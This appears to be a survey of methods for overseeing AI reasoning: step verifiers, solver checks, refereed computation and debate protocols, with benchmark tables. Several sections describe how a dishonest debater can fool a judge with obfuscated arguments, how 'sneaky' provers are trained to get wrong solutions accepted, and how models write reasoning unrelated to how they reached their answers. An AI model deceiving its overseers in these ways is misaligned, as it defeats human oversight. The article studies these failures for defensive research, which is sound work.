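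Kamoi and colleagues found that training verifiers on 40,000 formal steps helped them judge steps written in ordinary language. Given a right and a wrong step from ProcessBench, a verifier based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored the right one higher 85.8 percent of the time, up from 75.9 percent before training. The benefit was smaller when the verifier chose among seven complete solutions, with average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rising from 64.8 to 66.2 percent.

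*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels steps written in ordinary prose more directly. A model writes a proof in which each sentence has a matching line of Lean, without seeing whether the Lean compiles. The first step whose Lean line fails, and every step after it, gets the label "incorrect". A second model tries to remove cases where only the Lean syntax was at fault. This produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

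These labels are more reliable when they mark a proof correct than when they mark it incorrect. In an audit of the data before final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the translation into Lean. Even in the two largest categories they kept, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Opus 5 can also be wrong, but a verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject sound steps.

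Rahman and colleagues label reasoning steps without using people or known answers. A model checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides the label for each step. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89 percent of the steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. As with repeated judge scores, voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes on most of its checks.

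### How well current models find wrong steps

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models and several small trained verifiers in October 2026. The table shows their scores in percent.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
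| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |

The columns use different metrics. On LeanPRM-Bench, a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly, while on PRMBench it gets credit for finding the first error. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. The other two columns average the accuracy on correct and incorrect work. IMO-GradingBench consists of olympiad proofs graded by people.

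A verifier that scores 86 percent is still not accurate enough to be trusted alone on hard problems. If the score means that it accepts 86 percent of correct solutions and 14 percent of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 6. On a problem that the generator solves 5 percent of the time, only 24 percent of accepted solutions would be correct.

Scores also depend on what a benchmark counts as an error. The verifier trained on PRM800K does better than the other small model on ProcessBench, which treats a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. The LeanPRM labels are stricter. On PRMBench, a 4-billion-parameter verifier does about as well as the commercial models, so disputed labels may limit the scores as much as ability does. A team should decide whether a true but unjustified step counts as an error before comparing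 verifiers.

### How errors accumulate over a trace

If false alarms are independent and one flagged step is enough to reject a trace, a verifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of correct steps rejects 26 percent of flawless 30-step traces. The chance that it flags none of the 30 steps is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 74 percent. The table shows the share of flawless traces rejected at other false-alarm rates and trace lengths.

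| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

If false alarms were independent, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17 percent per step to reject no more than 5 percent of flawless 30-step traces. They probably cluster, for example in traces that use an unusual method. The verifier then rejects fewer flawless traces, but those it rejects will tend to fail again on a retry.

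A longer trace does not make the verifier more likely to catch an error. If a trace has one wrong step and the verifier misses 10 percent of wrong steps, it has a 10 percent chance of missing that step, however many correct steps the trace contains.

### What resampling single steps can guarantee

False alarms do less damage if the protocol checks each step as the model writes it, because the model then has to replace only one step instead of the whole trace. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan et al.) analyses this procedure, in which one or more generators propose a next step until the verifier accepts one. The system keeps the accepted step before moving to the next. If the verifier rejects too many proposals in a row, the system returns "I don't know".

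Suppose a generator produces a correct next step half the time. Its chance of writing 30 correct steps in a row is about one in a billion. If a perfect verifier checks each step, the generator needs two proposals per step on average, or 60 in total. If the system allows up to 15 proposals per step, it fails to finish fewer than one problem in a thousand.

The paper's main theorem covers learned verifiers, which make mistakes. Let *γ* be the share of problems on which, at every step, at least one generator has a reasonable chance of continuing correctly. Let *ε*<sub>s</sub> and *ε*<sub>c</sub> be error rates that depend on how often the learning procedure accepts wrong steps and rejects right ones, and let *δ* be a small allowance for unlucky training data. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the finished system:

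- returns a wrong trace on at most a share *ε*<sub>s</sub> of problems;
- returns "I don't know" on at most (1 − *γ*) + *ε*<sub>c</sub> + *ε*<sub>s</sub> + *δ*.

If *γ* is 0.90, *ε*<sub>c</sub> is 0.04, and *ε*<sub>s</sub> and *δ* are both 0.01, the system is wrong on at most 1 percent of problems and abstains on at most 16 percent. A weaker generator raises only the limit on abstentions, so the user may get fewer answers. This is useful for oversight because the accepted answers don't become less reliable.

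The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The set of verifiers that the learner can choose from must include a perfect one, each step must be checkable from the problem and the steps before it, and new problems must resemble the training problems. Training also requires either an expert to mark where traces go wrong or a complete list of correct traces for each problem. A step must make progress, as well as be valid, to count as correct. Nobody can confirm the first assumption for a neural network that judges legal or medical prose, so for such a system the theorem is more useful for guiding design than for estimating error rates.

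Requiring a learner never to accept a wrong step can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 10 mistakes before it finds the right one. A learner under this requirement can make 1,023. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different trace and only one of those traces is wrong. The learner must then reject every trace that any remaining candidate rejects, and each false alarm eliminates only one candidate. If it were allowed to accept one wrong trace, it could accept everything until that happened, and the mistake would identify the right verifier.

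It also helps to train the verifier on traces generated using its own feedback. After a false alarm, in which the verifier rejects a correct step, a generator may propose a bad step that it would otherwise never have written. Examples collected with a perfect verifier contain no false alarms, so they leave out these bad steps. Balcan and colleagues prove that training on examples from a perfect verifier can greatly increase the rate of wrong acceptances for the same amount of training data.

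### Guiding generation with an imperfect verifier

Fadeeva and colleagues tested a related procedure on real models. Their system gives each proposed step two scores. *V* is the step verifier's estimate of how likely the step is to be right, and *Q* is another model's estimate of how likely the trace is to still reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with probability (*V* × *Q*)<sup>*α*</sup>, where a larger *α* makes it stricter. If it rejects five proposals for a step, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five traces this way and returns the most common answer.

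The researchers used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a verifier with 7 billion. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in science, common sense and logic. Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial traces.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One trace, no verifier | 47.9% | 587 |
| Most common answer of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
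| Votes of 25 weighted by verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search on *V* | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search on *Q*, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, *α* = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search on step scores did worse overall than writing a single trace with no verifier. It did better on the two mathematics benchmarks, but on science questions it scored 44.8 percent, against 56.0 percent for the single trace. The verifier was trained on mathematics solutions, and a search that always takes the highest score also selects steps that the verifier overrates. It can end up with steps that are true but useless, such as restating the problem. Adding *Q* to the beam search raised its average from 46.0 to 53.6 percent.

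Verifier-guided self-consistency improved modestly on the best alternative at *α* = 10, by 2.4 percentage points, but scored below it at *α* = 1, with 59.5 percent. It used roughly 140 times as much computation as a single trace. All the generators had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the benefit for frontier models is unknown. The method improves accuracy but does not filter out unreliable answers, because it always returns one. At *α* = 1, all five proposals failed on about 46 percent of steps. An oversight protocol could abstain after a run of such failures.

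### Translating steps into logic

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check the reasoning itself rather than to label training data. In the VeriCoT system, a language model translates each step into a logical formula. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the formula contradicts what the system has already established and, if not, whether it follows from it. If the formula neither contradicts nor follows from what is established, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense, and Z3 checks whether the formula follows once that premise is added.

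In the paper's example, a document states that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model answers in four steps.

| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same facts | Question |
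| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None, since it follows from the earlier steps | |

The third step differs from the document's rule but follows from it, because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. If the document had no such rule, VeriCoT would label the step "ungrounded". Its other two error labels are "contradiction" and "untranslatable".

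The added premises determine what the solver can detect. Suppose the second step said that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would find a contradiction, but their premise sets only an upper limit on his age, and 15 is below that limit. By their definitions, the step would be ungrounded. To find a contradiction, the system would also need the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

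A false premise can also make a bad argument pass. The solver checks that the steps follow from the premises, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true and whether the formulas match the meaning of the steps. VeriCoT can ask a second model to review the premises. In the researchers' tests, such a model accepted between 84 and 96 percent of them, depending on the source and the dataset. A person can also review them, which is easier than searching the whole trace for unstated assumptions.

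Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA). The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | All answers right | Traces that pass | Right answers among passing traces | Right answers among rejected traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76% | 45% | 94% | 61% |
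| BioASQ | 81% | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA | 80% | 15% | 87% | 79% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but almost none on the biomedical questions, where rejected traces led to right answers nearly as often as accepted ones. Some of the rejected traces may have had real faults, so the figures don't show how often the check rejected sound reasoning. Still, someone who wanted only the answers would have discarded three quarters of the biomedical answers for little benefit. A newer model might translate more steps successfully.

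Sending the errors back to the model raised the share of traces that passed by 8 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about 1 point on two datasets and fell by nearly 2 points on the logic puzzles.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The BioASQ result points to the condition that fails most often, which is that a failed step should count against the answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports this problem in pilot debates on mathematics. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and models often reached right answers through illogical steps. To find out whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, but the same thing happened.

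Elasky and colleagues describe a transcript from the earlier pilots in which the task was to find the largest value of a ratio over a family of sequences. The proposer asserted that a sequence falling by equal amounts gives the maximum, and computed the right number. The critic accepted the assertion. Neither model proved that no other sequence does better, which was the hardest part of the problem.

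A judge who rejects an answer because one of its reasoning steps is wrong is assuming that right answers usually have sound steps. Suppose 60 percent of answers are right, and 90 percent of wrong answers contain a bad step. If only 5 percent of right answers contain one, finding a bad step lowers the probability that the answer is right from 60 to 8 percent. If half of right answers contain one, the probability falls only to 45 percent, and a critic who points out a genuine error can lead the judge to reject a right answer. Code is different because an input on which a program fails shows that the program itself is wrong, whatever reasoning produced it.

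Elasky and colleagues conclude that the models are "laundering reasoning", meaning that the written steps are not how they reached the answer. The problems were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a model might have found a pattern in a few small cases, guessed the right number from it, and then written a faulty general argument. The researchers do not report how many problems they used or how often correct answers came with faulty arguments, so the pilot points to a possible problem without showing how common it is.

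Other experiments also suggest that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with what determined its output. Rahman and colleagues tried giving their checking model the right final answer before it judged the steps. Verifiers trained on the resulting labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 for verifiers trained on labels from majority voting without the answer. When the verifiers also wrote out their reasons, the gap grew to 2.5 points. The researchers attribute the gap to the checking model passing flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and faulting sound steps when it was wrong. If so, the model's verdicts on the steps partly reflected the answer it had been shown.

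In 2026, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models to write explanations that convey a verifier's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an explanation can convey the verdict without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A judge might therefore predict quite well from an explanation whether an answer is right, but be unable to refute the answer by finding a mistake in the explanation.

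A team can test on its own tasks whether the model's answers depend on its written reasoning by changing one important step and letting the model continue from there. If the model doesn't correct the change and still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

### Grading the steps against a rubric

Elasky and colleagues propose to grade the steps themselves. A rubric lists what a good solution must establish, and the judge decides on each item separately. For the problem about sequences, it might require the solution to:

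1. restate the inequality as a question about the largest value of a ratio;
2. prove that no sequence gives a larger ratio than the one that falls by equal amounts;
3. compute the ratio for that sequence.

The transcript with the right number would fail the second item. A critic who pointed out the missing proof would give the judge a reason directly relevant to the verdict, because the judge is now evaluating the argument.

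Nobody knows yet how well this works in debates, since Elasky and colleagues leave it to future work. The closest evidence is the IMO-GradingBench column above. Commercial models judged whether whole olympiad proofs were fully correct, and they were right 81 to 85 percent of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs. Single rubric items may be easier to judge than whole proofs, but the benchmark result doesn't test whether they are.

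A rubric is also a specification and has the usual weaknesses of one. If its author had a particular solution in mind, a valid proof by another method could fail. The second item above avoids some of this risk by stating what the solution must prove, but not how. Rubric grading suits only users who need the argument, not just the number.

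## What a judge can guarantee by checking a single step

A trace with a million steps is too long for any person to check, and even a good step verifier would raise false alarms. But if two parties disagree about the result, the judge may need to check only one step, because their disagreement must start at some step. Computer scientists have proved when this is enough to settle who is right, for a judge who could check any step but has time for only a few.

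### Tracing a disagreement to one step

Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times, keeping only the last two digits. Alice reports 56 and Bob reports 64. The judge asks both for the number after four doublings, then for the number halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on.

| Steps completed | Alice's number | Bob's number | Where the disagreement starts |
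|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 64 | Between steps 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | Between steps 4 and 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 66 | Between steps 4 and 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | At step 6 |

Alice and Bob agree on 32 after five steps and disagree about the sixth. The judge doubles 32, gets 64 and rules for Alice. Finding the disputed step in a program of about a million steps takes only 20 halvings, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576.

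This procedure is called refereed computation. The state of a real program can fill gigabytes of memory, so in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) the parties send a short fingerprint of each state, called a hash. For the disputed step, one party also supplies a log of the memory the step reads and writes, which lets the referee recompute the hash. The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the program's length and memory size. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), protocols of this kind are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on a single untrusted party.

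The method needs a deterministic computation, one that always gives the same result from the same starting point. Otherwise, two honest parties can disagree. This happens even with ordinary machine-learning programs, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Verde* (2025), a refereed protocol for such programs, fixes the order of operations. Two parties must run the program, which at least doubles the total computation.

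Both parties must also be able to name the state at any point, and at least one must be honest. If both lie, the judge may rule for the one that was right about the disputed step, even though its final answer is wrong. If both tell the same lie, there is no disputed step for the judge to check.

Reasoning in ordinary language rarely meets these conditions. Two honest models can reach the same answer by different arguments, which leaves no common midpoint to compare. And halving the argument until one disputed step remains doesn't settle the dispute if the judge can't assess that step.

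### Debate

Debate applies the same idea to arguments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and the researchers describe whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

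*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a debate about code can narrow to a single fact. One model writes a large software change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single library call. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

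Counting primes gives a more exact example. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and because her two counts must add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

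Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more for its output and two inputs.

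These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. That is easy up to 1,000 but impossible for very large ranges, so a Bob with limited computing power might know that Alice is wrong and still pick the half she counted correctly.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the computation that an honest debater needs and treats human judgement as a black box. A debater or judge can ask it a question and receive a verdict, but cannot inspect how it reaches the verdict. This matters because the classical methods for checking a single untrusted party need an exact description of the whole computation, which nobody can write for human judgement.

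Suppose a procedure settles a question in *T* steps, some of which consult human judgement with questions of length *l*. The protocol has three parts:

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person if necessary.

The theorem gives the following costs, where *O* means "grows no faster than, apart from a constant factor":

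- An honest debater needs time *O*(*T* log *T*).
- The judge needs time *O*(*l* log *T*).
- The judge consults human judgement *O*(1) times, a number that doesn't depend on *T*.

The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Doubling the length of the procedure roughly doubles the debaters' work but doesn't change the number of human judgements.

In this version, the judge and debaters can cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that haven't seen the rest of the debate. Without cross-examination, Alice and Bob can find the disputed step by repeated halving, as in refereed computation. The judge's time is then *O*(*S* log *T*), where *S* is the amount of memory the procedure uses.

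Human verdicts also vary, so a second theorem covers judgements expressed as probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and excludes one as flawed, predicting that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge polls raters and compares the result with it.

The judge needs *O*(*K*²) ratings, however long the procedure is, where *K* is a constant that limits how much small changes in the raters' probabilities can affect the final answer. That can still be too many human judgements to collect in practice. Even with *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The researchers chose the constants in the formula to make the proof work, not to keep the number small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

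The theorems count only the judge's questions to real people. Alice and Bob consult their own predictions of human judgement, which the model assumes are accurate. The model also takes human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, the protocol accepts the same mistake. If no person can judge the disputed step, the theorems don't apply.

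Alice must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short. For a large software change, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose using human judges only in training. Once the models are in use, Bob still checks Alice's work, and the system accepts her answer unless he points out a flaw. A more cautious protocol could send each of Bob's objections to a person, who would check only the disputed step. This protocol would still miss any error that Bob failed to find or chose not to report.

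### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that someone may know an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They encountered it in 2020 while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 2,048-bit number is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. Bob runs a fast primality test and learns that the number isn't prime, so at least one of those two claims about factors is false. To tell which, he would need to learn something about the factors, which isn't feasible for a number this large with known methods on an ordinary computer.

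Alice can keep dividing the range into smaller intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. If her argument has 1,000 of these claims and only one is false, a judge who checks one claim at random has a 0.1 percent chance of picking the false one. To have a 95 percent chance, the judge must check 950 claims.

Ruling against Alice whenever Bob says "there is an error somewhere" would not work either, because Bob could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. A judge who checks only a few steps can't tell a correct argument from a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest one is also right.

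Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to defeat a debate, since Bob could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer but might well be false. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false assumptions that together support the wrong answer.

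Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because an honest Bob has enough computing power to check all of Alice's steps. The guarantee fails if the argument is too long for Bob to check, or if he can't judge individual steps reliably. The judge could then assess any step Bob named, but Bob wouldn't know which one to name.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes Bob's task so that he doesn't have to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

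1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

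Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol measures it by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and one is false but neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains very little.

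However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Each subclaim estimate would again be off by only 0.1, but his estimate for the whole claim would be completely wrong. An honest Alice would gain as little as the dishonest one did.

The protocol therefore gives an honest Alice a guarantee only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, for every *ε* and however the errors are combined. If *ρ* is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

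| Argument | *ρ* |
|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do | About 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | 50 |
| A conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be right | 1,000 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 favourable studies, or about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, while in the second row one wrong study is enough.

In most proofs and many arguments about programs, as in the last row, one bad step can invalidate the conclusion, so prover-estimator debate suits them poorly. The researchers suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, Alice could offer enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

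### What the theorem leaves open

Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim. By the main theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a *ρ*-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Against any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff below

P(Alice answers correctly) / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*.

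Here *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. The protocol needs stability only to protect an honest Alice. If she uses an unstable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but Bob can still limit her payoff when her answer is wrong.

The payoffs can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/4,096, so *η* must be much smaller than that to distinguish her from a dishonest one. The proven limit on Bob's work grows with 1/*η*² and exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split.

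The theorem concerns average payoffs over many questions, which makes it more useful for training than for deciding whether to accept one answer. It also proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof uses the correct answers to construct it, so it doesn't provide a practical way to find one. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such a strategy, or which real problems have stable arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

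The judge's final check is essential. If nobody can assess the last claim, the remaining payoffs mostly depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, and a dishonest Bob can give estimates that are perfectly consistent but wrong.

### A guarantee for each question

A newer protocol removes some of these limitations. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, using a measure equivalent to *ρ*. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

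Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most of the 99 do not. Then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a 26 percent chance of picking one of them, even if he can't tell which they are. In general, his chance is at least 1/*ρ* at each level and at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> over a debate with *d* levels.

With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 3,070 independent debates are enough for a 95 percent chance. By comparison, the full tree ends in about 9.5 billion claims if each claim has 99 subclaims. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does.

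The calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of the 3,070 debates about 95 percent of the time, so a protocol that rejected her answer after a single loss would usually reject it. Allowing a few losses wouldn't help much, because a dishonest Alice might lose only about three debates. The judge's error rate on single claims therefore has to be well below 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

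Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. Bob and the judge together need on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> queries, which is about a million for a million-step argument in which every step must be right. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't reduce this number, because each split has *ρ* = 2 and 20 levels of splitting give 2<sup>20</sup>, which is also about a million. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to check only one step of such an argument because Bob checks the rest.

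### Protocols with only one prover

Every form of debate needs an opponent who is able and motivated to expose a wrong answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic in some settings and study protocols with a single untrusted prover. A general solution is impossible because, if a conclusion depends on every one of many human judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

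The protocols can work without an opponent if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction *ε* of the human judgements are wrong. The verifier then needs to check only a random sample of the judgements. The prover must also use interactive proofs and cryptography to show that it combined the judgements correctly. This requires an exact description of the computation, and the verifier must be able to check the sampled judgements.

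Other researchers have trained neural networks to play these roles. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which a verifier learns to judge answers while a prover learns to get its answers accepted. Kirchner and colleagues used a similar game in 2024 to make solutions to school maths problems easier to check. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately but the sneaky provers' solutions less accurately.

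Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* compares several such games, including versions with one prover and with two. In its code-validation experiment, a weaker language model judges programs with help from stronger models that it can't trust. The verifier in these experiments is a trained network, which may misjudge the step that matters. The theorems don't cover such mistakes, so the verifier's error rate has to be measured by testing.

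## Helping a weaker judge with an independent critic

A judge is especially likely to make mistakes when it is a language model weaker than the one that wrote the answer and can't check the answer by running a program. It has to decide by reading, so it may accept a persuasive wrong answer. One remedy is to have a second strong model examine the answer and tell the judge where to look. Experiments on this idea have had mixed results, but a study of code and logic tasks gives some indication of when it works.

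### Four protocols for the same answer

The function `longest_run`, which wrongly returns 1 for an empty list, shows how the protocols differ. Suppose a judge has to decide without running it whether it is correct.

1. In the answer-only protocol, the judge reads the request and the function, then decides.
2. In consultancy, the judge also hears the proposer defend the function, perhaps by tracing it on [1, 2, 2].
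3. With a critic's opening, the judge instead reads one message from a critic that has examined the function and agrees or disagrees with it. A good critic would point out that the loop never runs for an empty list, so the function returns 1.
4. In a full debate, the proposer and the critic both make speeches and can answer each other before the judge decides.

Results depend on who chooses the answer each model defends. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to a 2023 paper by Julian Michael and colleagues. In the early experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than they were with debate. Some of that difference comes from making a lone model defend a wrong answer. Fabien Roger described open consultancy in 2024, in which the model defends whichever answer it believes, making the comparison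 with debate fairer.

Results also depend on what the judge can see. Debate did well in experiments where the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so part of that advantage came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges of strong models on mathematics, code and logic, and found that debate had smaller gains over consultancy.

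### The May 2026 experiments

Elasky and colleagues compared all four protocols on tasks where the judge could see everything except the correct verdict. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. The researchers then checked the judge's verdicts against hidden tests or hidden grids.

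The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong answers. For each class, F1 is twice the number of answers the judge correctly put in that class, divided by the number it put there plus the number that belong there. The table shows two judges' results on the same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | F1 on right answers | F1 on wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
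|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 60 | 30 | 120 / 150 = 0.80 | 20 / 50 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Careful judge | 57 | 10 | 114 / 127 = 0.90 | 60 / 73 = 0.82 | 0.86 |

The lenient judge gives 70 correct verdicts out of 100, but its macro-F1 is only 0.60 because it accepts three quarters of the wrong answers.

The next table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts under each protocol. The last column is the gain in macro-F1, in points, from consultancy to full debate.

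| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 1.4 |
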